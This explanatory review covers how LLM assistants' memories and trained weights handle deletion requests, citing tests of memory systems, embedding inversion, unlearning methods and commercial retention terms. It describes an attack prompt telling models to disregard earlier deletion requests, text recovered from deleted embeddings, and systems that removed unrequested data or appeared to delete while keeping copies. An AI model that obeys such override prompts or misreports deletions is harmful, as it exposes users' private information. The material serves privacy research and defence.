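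LangMem was the only system that could remove notes reliably enough to matter during a dialogue, and only because Xie and colleagues switched on a feature that is off by default. LangMem searches for notes related to the current messages and can remove only those it finds. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it forgot 66.7% of the targets in the shortest dialogues but 21.9% in the longest. It also removed things nobody had asked it to, including a user's street address. It scored 20% for keeping unrelated facts, but this was only partly due to over-deletion, since it could state only half of the facts tested in the control dialogues, where nobody asked it to forget anything.

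Full Context has no separate memory. The model receives the entire conversation and follows the instruction not to use part of it. DeepSeek followed this instruction too broadly, and 66 of its 81 errors on unrelated facts were a blanket reply that it had no such information. Full Context did worst against the attack that told the model to disregard earlier deletion requests, resisting 9.7% of these attacks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 25.2% with DeepSeek. This is deletion in the weakest sense, because the information is only hidden and a later instruction can reverse that.

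When asked to replace a value, every system gave the new one at least 61.9% of the time with the two models in the table. But a system can give the new value without removing the old one, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of attacks aimed at the old value.

BEMULA tests only requests made in conversation. Xie and colleagues never used a delete button or deletion command, even where the software has one, because they wanted to know whether the assistant would act on ordinary language. They also judged the systems by their answers, so a system could pass by hiding a fact it still stored. The dialogues are synthetic and came from a single generation process. The systems are components for building assistants, and a commercial product may handle the same request with other software.

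Even with these limits, chance does not explain the poor scores. The 95% confidence intervals for direct questions, which account for the small number of dialogues, all end at or below 60.2%. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 98 of the 100 answers that Xie and colleagues checked.

### When the user identifies the exact message

BEMULA is difficult partly because it requires working out what the user wants removed. Ohrimenko's tests of DeLLM don't require this, because each request specifies the message to delete. DeLLM then uses the contexts it has recorded to delete that message and every reply that depends on it.

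Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with two simpler arrangements. One model had no memory between messages, so its correct answers show how often the model guesses correctly. The other kept the conversation and was told to remove whatever the user asked. The first test used 100 invented people, each with ten personal statements, one of which the user later deleted. The second used facts about fictitious authors, with 40 to delete and 400 to keep. The table shows the share of questions about the deleted facts that each system answered correctly.

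| Model and system | People, before | People, after | Authors, before | Authors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, no memory | 1% | 1% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, with memory | 100% | 96% | 75% | 70% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 95% | 27.5% |
| gpt-5-nano, no memory | 1.7% | 1.7% | 35% | 35% |
| gpt-5-nano, with memory | 100% | 98.5% | 89% | 95% |
| gpt-5-nano, DeLLM | 100% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 37.5% |

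After deletion, DeLLM scores at most 2.5 percentage points above the model with no memory, a difference of one answer out of 40 in the author test. A model that has never seen the facts can guess about a third of them, which is the only reason the scores of 27.5% and 37.5% look high. Ohrimenko also inspected the database and found nothing left that contained the answers.

The model with memory mostly did not follow the requests, and gpt-5-nano answered more questions about the authors correctly after the user asked it to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests that this happened because the requests repeated the facts and put them closer to the questions. A forget request similarly gives Naive RAG another copy of the facts.

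DeLLM's accuracy on the author facts it was supposed to keep rose from 83.5% to 89.3% with gpt-4.1-nano and from 76.3% to 85.3% with gpt-5-nano, possibly because fewer irrelevant messages took up space in the context.

A simpler method is to delete every message similar enough in meaning to the one the user specified, without recording any dependencies. On 20 of the invented people, a loose similarity threshold of 0.2 left 9% of the deleted facts recoverable and reduced accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%. A threshold of 0.1 matched DeLLM's deletion rate but reduced that accuracy to 25.8%. The same settings gave quite different results on another set of conversations, so a developer could not choose one threshold and keep it.

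These figures are not comparable with BEMULA's because DeLLM did not have to interpret a vague request and nobody attacked it with trick questions. The conversations were also simpler than real ones, with users mostly stating separate facts and the model giving very short replies.

### Withdrawing and rebuilding derived memories

An assistant that carries out tasks uses its memories to produce more than replies. It may save search results, a project summary or a procedure for using a tool, and act on them weeks later. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this material stays in use after its source is gone. They gave six memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, the same events from recorded agent runs in two existing benchmarks, one for tool use and one for long tasks that depend on memory.

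After a deletion, the six systems left between 69.8% and 89.6% of the affected items available to the agent. After corrections and changes to tools, the figure reached 94.3%. More than 92% of the agent's later actions still used the outdated information. The count of affected items includes every item that drew on the deleted source, whether or not its text reveals anything, so it is a better measure of continued influence than of disclosure.

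MemoRepair, a system proposed by Zhao and colleagues, first takes everything derived from the deleted item out of use. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, checks each new version and returns only those that pass. Leaving the old versions available during the repair would make it about twice as fast but would let the agent act on deleted information.

Rebuilding everything may cost more than it is worth, so MemoRepair chooses. For each item *i*, let *wᵢ* be the value of a new version, *cᵢ* the cost of producing it, and *xᵢ* either 1 (rebuild) or 0 (leave out). The system maximises

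Σ (*wᵢ* − λ*cᵢ*) *xᵢ*

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. An item can be rebuilt only if the system also rebuilds every item it needs, which in symbols is *xᵢ* ≤ *xⱼ* whenever *i* needs *j*.

Suppose a daily summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 5, and a profile entry that needs the summary has a value of 2 and a cost of 2. With λ at 0.3, the setting in the main experiments, the summary has a net value of 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 and the profile entry has a net value of 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4. The system would not rebuild the summary alone, but the two together have a net value of 0.9, so it rebuilds both. A standard algorithm finds the best selection exactly, even with many such dependencies.

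MemoRepair left 0% of the affected items in use because its first step withdraws all of them. The experiment is therefore more informative about how many items are lost. After deletions, MemoRepair returned new versions of 22.4% of the repairable items in the tool-use runs and 5.1% in the memory tasks. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%, so most of the loss came from items that could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

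The 0% result also depends on a complete record of what each item was derived from. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing links from the record at random. With 0.5% of links missing, 8.6% of the affected items stayed in use, rising to 17.7% with 1% missing and 61.8% with 5% missing. The errors multiply because one missing link can hide everything further along the chain. A provider whose software sometimes fails to record what the model read could therefore miss much of what it has to delete.

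Some agents also store a skill as a small set of adjusted model weights, which MemoRepair cannot erase by withdrawing text. In one test of such an agent, it needed both withdrawal and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. Withdrawal alone stopped the use of outdated stored items but suppressed only 12.5% of the deleted material in the weights. Unlearning alone suppressed 85.7% of that material but left outdated items in 83.4% of later actions.

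Ameur and colleagues describe two further approaches. ForgetAgent, by Singhal, deletes information from each layer of an assistant's memory and issues a receipt. The deletion is logical rather than physical, so the user still has to trust the provider's storage. Yao and colleagues' method replays an agent's past run without the forgotten input. In principle, the agent ends up with the memories it would have had if the user had never sent that input, which is close to the ideal run in the 2020 definition of deletion. Ameur and colleagues object that replaying takes a lot of computation and leaves old data in storage.

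### Text recovered from deleted embeddings

The tests so far concern what an assistant uses or reveals. Someone with access to the provider's disks may find more, for example in embeddings, which preserve enough of a text's meaning for another program to reconstruct part of the text.

Vec2Text, the program used in the main experiments on recovering text from embeddings, guesses the original text and computes the guess's embedding. It then revises the guess to bring that embedding closer to the stored one, and can repeat this step. A deleted embedding that is still stored is therefore an imperfect copy of the message.

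Vector databases often keep such copies because of how they search. Many use a structure called HNSW, which links each embedding to its nearest neighbours so that a search can follow the links towards the best match. Removing an embedding can break the paths to others, so the software usually marks it as deleted and leaves it in place. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, tested three products by storing 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in each and deleting 500.

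In ChromaDB, the deleted items no longer appeared in query results, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file and almost identical to the originals. The kind of FAISS index that Chakraborttii and colleagues tested has no working deletion function, so every embedding stayed there too. The evidence for Weaviate is indirect. Its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, but the researchers could not read its storage format and did not extract any embeddings.

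The reconstructed texts shared little exact wording with the originals, scoring 0.207 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. But they often contained identifying details. From 98 biographies of living people, Vec2Text recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places. From 1,000 artificial medical records, it recovered 49.9% of patients' surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers. It also gave the right gender in 73.4% of records, though guessing would often succeed too.

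Vec2Text did much worse on real medical notes. Without further training, it recovered almost nothing from 100 intensive-care notes, with a ROUGE-L score of about 0.005. Training it on medical text and using a more thorough search raised the score to 0.232 on records held out for testing. Vec2Text also did poorly on OpenAI embeddings, scoring 0.020. DeLLM uses this kind of embedding, as do the BEMULA systems that need embeddings.

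Chakraborttii and colleagues nevertheless claim that an attacker does not need to know which embedding model the victim used. To test this, they appear to have taken texts already reconstructed from one model's embeddings and used three other models to compare them with the originals. This shows that the reconstructions preserved some meaning, but not that Vec2Text could invert the other models' embeddings. The low OpenAI score suggests that the choice of model matters a good deal, at least for this attack. But the embeddings remain on the disk, and an attacker could use a better program on them later.

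An embedding that is only marked as deleted can also keep affecting searches, because the software still passes through it to reach other items. In a test on a small FAISS index, 95% of result lists differed from those of an index that did not contain the deleted embeddings. The queries were all close to deleted items, so the effect on ordinary searches is probably smaller.

As a remedy, Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the embeddings and destroyed the key when the user deleted them. Vec2Text then recovered nothing, and the operation took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings. The method protects old backups only if the embeddings were already encrypted when the provider copied them. The provider must also erase the key completely, since an ordinary deletion in SQLite can leave it readable in unused parts of the database file.

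### Planted secrets in model-written memories

Encrypting a deleted embedding does not affect a summary that paraphrases the message. Ameur and colleagues measured how often this happens by adding 35 messages containing secrets to the LoCoMo conversations. One message, for example, gave a new door code and the name of the building's manager. The secrets used random numbers and invented words that could not have come from anywhere else. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then wrote summaries and facts from the conversations, with no indication of which messages had been added.

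After the user asked the system to forget all 35 messages, a simulated attacker received every file and all the remaining keys, and tried four methods of recovering the deleted information. The first searched the readable memories for the exact secret, and the second searched the raw contents of the files for it. The third compared the remaining embeddings with the true sentence and 99 decoys, and succeeded if the true sentence was the closest match. The fourth looked for derived memories that still revealed the secret's topic.

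The experiment compared logical deletion with three forms of encryption. The first gives each item its own key. The second follows the proposal for deleted embeddings and gives all the items from a period, here five sessions, one shared key. To forget one item, the system re-encrypts the others from that period under a new key and destroys the old one. The third is Linera, whose keys depend on the items that each memory came from. The first five columns of figures show how many of the 35 secrets the attacker recovered. The last column shows results from a repeat with 71 secrets and a 7-billion-parameter model.

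| Method | Readable memory | Raw files | Embeddings | Topic | Any method, of 35 | Any method, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 14 | 35 | 26 | 22 | 35 | 70 |
| One key per item | 14 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 22 | 67 |
| One key per period | 14 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, attributed rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, sound rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two simpler forms of encryption removed every secret from the raw files but left the model's own copies readable. The larger model took better notes, which made deletion harder because it wrote the exact secret into a derived memory in 60 of 71 cases, compared with 14 of 35 for the smaller model.

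Giving the model less text at a time has the same drawback. With four-turn windows, the larger model copied 68 of the 71 secrets, and the attacker recovered 69 despite separate keys for each item. Linera still revealed none under the sound rule. Short windows reduce the number of memories lost to a deletion, but they may leave more secrets behind if the provider doesn't track what each memory came from.

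Linera's advantage comes partly from the methods it was compared with, which erased only the message the user had identified, as they are designed to do. Ameur and colleagues did not test a system like MemoRepair, which would also have withdrawn the summaries but might have left their contents in the files.

The test also assumes an unusually well-equipped attacker who can read raw files and embeddings. Someone who could only talk to the assistant would depend on what remained in readable memories. The test is therefore more relevant to a stolen server or a dishonest employee. All the models that wrote memories were small by current standards, so how often a leading commercial model copies secrets is unknown.

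### Deleted text in mem0's history

Ameur and colleagues also tested mem0, which did badly in BEMULA. They gave version 2.2.1 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for every memory on the relevant topics and called the delete command on each match, so this time deletion did not depend on mem0's model acting on a request.

All three secrets were still in mem0's files after the delete command, although to a user it appeared to have worked. The command had removed three of the 11 memories, and none of the remaining ones mentioned a secret. One copy was in the database behind mem0's search index, and another was in a history table, where mem0 records changes to each memory. The delete command itself had written the old text to that table. In a longer run with 60 messages and the 7-billion-parameter model, Ameur and colleagues deleted 20 memories and then found six secrets in the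 history.

Connecting mem0 to Linera required keeping this history in temporary memory, so that it never reached the disk. The attacker then found no secrets in the files from either run. But under the sound rule, only three of mem0's 130 memories survived the deletion in the longer run.

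## Experiments on removing data already used in training

Deleting and encrypting memories works because an assistant stores them separately from its language model. If Ruth had left "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI might also have trained a model on her chat about the treatment, and deleting the chat would not change that model.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in its training text. After each small batch of text, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. An engineer can't find Ruth's chat in the weights and erase it, because her text changed many weights slightly, later texts changed the same weights again, and each change depended partly on the ones before it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out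 in *Machine Unlearning* that training is also partly random. Two runs on the same data give different weights, so an engineer can't isolate Ruth's contribution by comparing models trained with and without her chat.

The provider can retrain the model without the chat, adjust the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining, or leave the weights alone and filter the model's outputs. Only retraining guarantees that the chat has no influence on the weights.

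Full retraining takes a lot of computation. Training Meta's Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million GPU-hours, according to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). That is about five weeks on 2,000 GPUs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility that a provider could collect deletion requests and retrain periodically, so that each run covers many requests.

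### Retraining only the affected part

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the retraining needed to remove a person's data by limiting in advance how much of the system that data could affect. Their method, SISA, divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. To answer a question, the system can take a majority vote among the models. If Ruth's data is in shard 7, the provider retrains only model 7, because the other models were not trained on her data.

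The software also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time and saves the weights before adding each one. If Ruth's data is in slice 30, the provider can restart training from the weights it saved just before adding that slice.

The guarantee is exact, but because training is random, it concerns the probabilities of different models and not one particular set of weights. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the part to forget. In the definition used by Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, unlearning is exact if

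distribution of Unlearn(Train(*D*), *F*) = distribution of Train(*D* without *F*)

Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to some stated tolerance.

SISA, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, processed eight deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. For 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy on such tasks to about two points, but the guarantee of removal then covers only the data in the shards.

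Sharding saves time only while the number of deletion requests is less than about three times the number of shards. If 60 requests fall at random among 20 shards, they affect about 19 of them on average, so the provider has to retrain almost everything. The provider also has to choose sharding before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can apply it afterwards to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

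In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) keeps a single model and records its training in enough detail to replay it. The log lists the examples in each batch, the random seed and the size of the adjustment. To delete some examples, the software returns to a copy of the weights saved before the first of them was used, then repeats the rest of the training with blanks in their place. In a test that removed a random 5% of examples, the replayed model matched a separately trained reference in all 2,775,208,960 parameters.

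The reference run also left blanks where the deleted examples had been, so it differs slightly from ordinary retraining, which would fill those places with other text. The tests ran on single GPUs with fixed software, a much simpler setup than those used to train commercial models. The savings depend on when the first deleted example appeared. If 99 deleted examples are scattered at random through a training run, the first appears on average 1% of the way through, and the provider must replay the other 99%.

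### How approximate unlearning changes the weights

Most unlearning methods for language models start from a finished model and train it a little further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual objective, which is to choose weights θ that minimise

*L*_forget(θ) + α × *L*_retain(θ)

The first term penalizes the model for retaining the text it should forget, and the second penalizes it for performing poorly on the text it should keep. The weight α sets the balance between them.

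Gradient ascent reduces the first term by reversing ordinary training. If training made "Tuesdays" more probable after "Ruth has treatment on", gradient ascent makes it less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text to be forgotten as an example of a bad answer and lowers its probability. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, when either method was used without the second term, the model scored zero on questions about the material it was supposed to keep.

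A low score on the forgotten material does not show that unlearning succeeded. In one test, Zhang and colleagues removed the Harry Potter novels from a model's training but kept articles from a fan wiki. A model retrained without the novels scored 28.9 out of 100 on questions about them, probably because the articles covered some of the same facts. One unlearned model scored 2.9, below the retrained model, so an observer could detect that someone had tried to remove the novels.

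Yoon and colleagues argue that many evaluations omit the comparison with a retrained model. TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, includes a retrained model and compares the probabilities that it and the unlearned model give to right and wrong answers. But several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count failure to give the right answer as forgetting. WMDP, another common benchmark, measures whether a model does worse on questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, but doesn't specify any training documents to remove. A model trained to reply "I don't know" can do well on tests like these even if the data still influences its weights. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match retraining.

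### Knowledge that returned after compression

Developers often compress a model by quantization, which rounds its weights to a smaller set of values so that it needs less memory. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that this could reverse unlearning. When the unlearning method was also designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

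The table shows how closely different models reproduced the text of the Harry Potter novels when given the beginning of a passage. A higher score means more overlap with the novels. The methods preserved other abilities either by continuing to train the model on the retained text or by keeping its predictions on that text close to its original predictions.

| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit |
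|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, similar predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, similar predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, to avoid damaging the model, and the rounding done in compression can erase these small changes. If the largest weight is 200, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives rounding steps of 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. A weight that unlearning moves from 3 to 5 rounds to 0 before and after the change at 4 bits, but to two different values at 8 bits. When enough changes are erased, the compressed unlearned model is almost the same as the compressed original. The retrained model had never learned the text,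 so compression did not restore it.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes to the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. This reduced the score in the last row after 4-bit compression from 70.9 to 16.1, but the model answered questions about the novels roughly as well as without the remedy. Under another method, the remedy reduced a measure of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. A newer method, *KUDA* (2026), showed no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits. Recovery through compression therefore appears to be a fault of particular methods, not an unavoidable result of approximate unlearning.

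### Relearning tests

Newer methods have had more trouble with relearning tests, which train an unlearned model a little further and measure how much knowledge returns. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports one such test of 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. A version made with RMU, which distorts the model's internal representation of hazardous topics, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had damaged them too badly to work properly.

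Regained accuracy does not prove that a model kept the old knowledge, since it may have learned it again. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested this with image classifiers retrained from scratch without one class of image. An existing relearning attack typically raised their accuracy on the missing class from zero to about 66% on one dataset and 85% on another. A relearning test therefore needs a retrained model for comparison.

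*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison with the language model Llama 2. The researchers trained it on the TOFU dataset, applied several unlearning methods, and then trained the resulting models on the forgotten text again. Models that had undergone gradient ascent or NPO, or been trained to answer "I don't know", quickly regained the answers. The paper's own method resisted relearning better but still fell short of retraining. The quick relearning is stronger evidence that the earlier methods had left some of the information in the model.

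Good results before relearning can also be misleading. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability when used to make a model forget 1% of TOFU. The next best method scored 0.828. Both methods did worse after one pass of training on the forgotten text.

An attacker who trains a model on Ruth's deleted chat must already have it, so these tests are mainly useful for detecting what remains in the weights. Training on other text is a more realistic threat. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which further training on unrelated, harmless information restored a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards.

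In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) tested whether information remained in image classifiers after applying 12 unlearning methods. Without any further training, they found internal features associated with the removed class and adjusted them while the classifier was running. With most methods, this restored much of the classifier's ability to recognise the removed class. New learning cannot explain this result. However, image classifiers are much simpler than language models.

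Researchers have suggested several reasons why knowledge remains in a model after unlearning. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal representations, which relearning easily restores. A method that changed weaker patterns reduced the amount of knowledge recovered. *GRIP* (2026) describes another problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialised parts of the network. Unlearning can redirect questions away from the parts that contain the knowledge without erasing it.

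Together, these experiments are strong evidence that gradient ascent and NPO often suppress information without removing it, but they don't show that every approximate method must do so. They also used public or invented material, so they don't measure how well a provider could remove one user's chat.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and preventing certain outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model retrained without any document containing a particular phone number might still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a model retrained without Ruth's chat could still have learned from other patients' conversations. If a colleague told it her age and address and that she was away every Tuesday, it might guess that she was having treatment.

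Their example from image generation is CommonCanvas, a model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still produce images resembling Mickey Mouse, because people's own photographs in the training data include the character.

A filter can block an answer about Ruth's treatment while the information remains in the weights, and it may need its own record of the treatment to recognise what to block. If the provider has published the weights, other people can run the model without the filter.

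The better remedy therefore depends on Ruth's objection. If the company used her chat without valid consent, she may want it removed from training even if the model would never repeat it. If she is worried that her colleagues will find out about the treatment, it is more important to stop the model from revealing it. Bogen and colleagues doubt that technical methods will improve greatly soon, but they accept that reasonable efforts may be enough in some legal contexts, even if the results are imperfect.

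Other researchers defend suppression on practical grounds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, calls it "a more pragmatic alternative" because complete removal is difficult to guarantee and may require changing all the weights, which can harm the model. Suppression can also provide a guarantee if its aim is narrow enough. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) limits how strongly a model prefers each forgotten token to plausible replacements, which caps the probability that it will reproduce the exact text. For example, if each of 20 forgotten tokens has a probability of at most one half given the tokens before it, the probability of producing the whole sequence is at most about one in a million.

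Such a guarantee would be useful for a password or a copyrighted passage, where the exact wording matters. It would help Ruth less, since a paraphrase would reveal her treatment just as clearly. Approximate unlearning may be an acceptable way to reduce her risk of disclosure, but the provider should not call it erasure.

### How likely a model is to reveal one chat

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. Each passage in the test set in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), for example, has 50 tokens of prompt and 50 tokens for the model to complete. To try this with Ruth's chat, an attacker would need to know or guess how it began.

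In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied how repetition affects memorisation. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, after inserting biographies, chats and other passages into the training data up to 256 times each. The risk of memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set. For example, models memorised a password that appeared once in the smaller set better than one that appeared once in the larger set. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

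*FlexOlmo* (2025) reports that the extraction rate for a sample of 10,000 mathematical documents was 1.6% for a model trained on that material and 0.7% for a larger system that included this model as one component. The researchers chose this dataset partly because it was small and the model had trained on it three times, which made extraction easier. The rate for text that appears once in a very large training set could be much lower.

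These findings suggest that a model is unlikely to repeat Ruth's chat word for word if it appeared once among trillions of tokens. The risk would be higher if she mentioned the treatment in many conversations, or if the provider used chats in a small, late stage of training. Larger models memorise more, according to earlier research summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), and attackers have extracted training text from commercial models despite their safeguards.

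A model might also reveal something about Ruth without repeating her words. In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the personas of the people in them. None of these studies measured how often a commercial assistant discloses its own users' chats, so the low estimate for Ruth is inferred from other kinds of text.

### Turning off training

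Turning off the training setting is meant to keep a user's future chats out of the provider's training data. It does not change a model already trained on their past chats. The provider may still train on past chats it has collected but not yet used, depending on its terms and on whether it checks the user's current setting before each training run.

If Ruth turns the setting off before she mentions her treatment, the provider should have nothing to unlearn. If she turns it off afterwards, she may still get most of the benefit of retraining from the provider's next model. Removing her chat from the training data and training that model from scratch gives the same result as exact unlearning, with little extra work. The old model stays unchanged for as long as the provider keeps it. Some of the chat's influence could also reach the new model if the provider starts from the old weights or trains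 on text the old model generated.

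## Deployed assistants: retention terms, outside tests and user studies

A provider's terms determine whether it may still train on chats it has already collected. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the assistant Claude, states that once a user turns off the setting that allows training, Anthropic will not use her earlier or later chats in future training. Training runs already in progress still include them.

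Ruth can't inspect Anthropic's servers to check this promise. An outsider can test what a commercial assistant keeps by deleting something and then looking for it in the assistant's later answers. If the model runs on a phone, the outsider can also search the phone's working memory.

### The terms of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

The table compares retention terms for personal accounts. Business accounts can have different terms. The ChatGPT terms come from OpenAI's memory instructions and its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The Gemini terms come mainly from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

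| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chat | The chat leaves the user's view at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | The chat and its activity record go; the notice sets no deadline for erasing stored copies | The chat leaves the history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days |
| Separately saved memories | Remain | Remain until the user deletes them | The retention page does not cover them |
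| Chats the user never deletes | No time limit | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | As long as "reasonably necessary" |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | No separate period for "Incognito" chats |
| Longer periods for some data | No fixed periods | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to 2 years for chats flagged as violations, 7 for their safety scores and 5 for feedback; up to 5 for de-identified training data |
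| Open-ended exceptions | De-identified chats; security and legal obligations | Security, fraud prevention, financial records and other business or legal purposes | Legal requirements, disputes and usage-policy violations |
| Turning memory off | Past chats and saved memories remain; information derived from past chats goes within 30 days | The notice does not specify what happens to information already derived from chats | The retention page does not cover this |

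Deleting a chat removes more in Gemini than in ChatGPT. According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, deleting a chat also deletes documents and small apps that the user created in it. In ChatGPT, a file saved to the user's Library remains after the chat is deleted. If Ruth had uploaded her appointment letter and the Library had saved a copy, she would have to delete that copy separately. But Google notes that deleting a shared Gemini chat does not delete its public link.

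Gemini also keeps a separate list of facts that users have asked it to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* directs users to the settings to edit or delete these entries. Ohrimenko found that users of Microsoft's Copilot can similarly delete both whole conversations and individual "Saved memories", but that deleting a saved memory leaves the information in the original conversation.

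For users covered by EU or UK law, Google cites consent as its legal basis for Gemini's Memory feature, so they have the right to withdraw that consent. For most other processing of Gemini chats, Google relies on its contract with the user, its legitimate interests or its legal obligations. Turning Memory off would therefore not by itself require Google to erase the chats.

### Copies that a deletion does not reach

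Google sends some Gemini chats to human reviewers, who assess the answers and suggest better ones. It disconnects the chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This gives users some privacy, but Google also cites it as its reason for keeping the reviewed copies when users delete their activity. The copies can remain for three years.

A reviewer might work out who Ruth was from a chat without her account name if she mentioned her employer, her hospital and her colleague. OpenAI's exception for chats that it has "de-identified and disassociated" from an account raises the same concern, because OpenAI does not explain on its retention page how much identifying text it removes.

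Anthropic may keep de-identified training data for up to five years, but it promises not to train future models on a chat that the user has deleted. To keep that promise, it presumably needs a way to match the deleted chat with its de-identified copy, but its retention page does not describe one.

Sending feedback can also extend retention. Gemini's Keep Activity setting saves chats to the user's account. If a user turns it off, Google normally keeps new chats for 72 hours. If she then submits feedback, even about one poor answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. It can keep reviewed feedback and the associated chats for up to three years.

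Anthropic keeps chats longer if its automated systems flag them as violations of its usage policy, so a harmless chat flagged by mistake could also remain for two years.

### Removing one fact from ChatGPT

OpenAI tells users who want to remove something ChatGPT remembers to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps. The information may also be in their custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to respond. Files added to a project or a custom version of ChatGPT stay until the user deletes the file, the project or the custom version.

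Besides deleting the saved memory and the original chat, Ruth would have to find and delete any other chats that mention her treatment, including archived ones, and the appointment letter in her Library. She would also have to disconnect her calendar, where the appointments still appear.

ChatGPT can help with the search. When it uses personal information in an answer, it may list sources below the answer, such as a past chat, a file or a saved memory. Ruth could ask about her Tuesdays and open any sources listed. But OpenAI warns that the list may omit some factors behind an answer, so an empty list would not prove that she had found everything.

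Turning off a ChatGPT memory setting does not always delete the stored information. When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules the information that ChatGPT derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off the use of chat history, but OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that this does not delete memories already saved. A user who later turns the setting back on could find the old entries still there.

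A separate option, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the remembered information shown in the summary. OpenAI does not say whether this option also deletes details the summary omits. None of these controls stops OpenAI from using limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

OpenAI warns that updates to memory may not take effect immediately, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Some accounts have a version history for saved memories, and OpenAI does not specify whether deleting a memory also deletes its earlier versions. In mem0, Ameur and colleagues found deleted secrets in a history table, among other places.

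Ruth could have avoided most of this work by using a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that such a chat creates no memories and that OpenAI does not train on it while it remains temporary. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If Ruth saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one. If she uses a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to another company, that company may keep the data for longer.

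### Facts that returned after deletion

In August 2026, Ohrimenko tested whether three commercial assistants would repeat information after a user tried to remove it. All three did.

A ChatGPT user stated a fact and asked the assistant to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. ChatGPT lets users delete a whole conversation but not a single message, so the original message was still in the chat history. That is the simplest explanation for why the fact reappeared.

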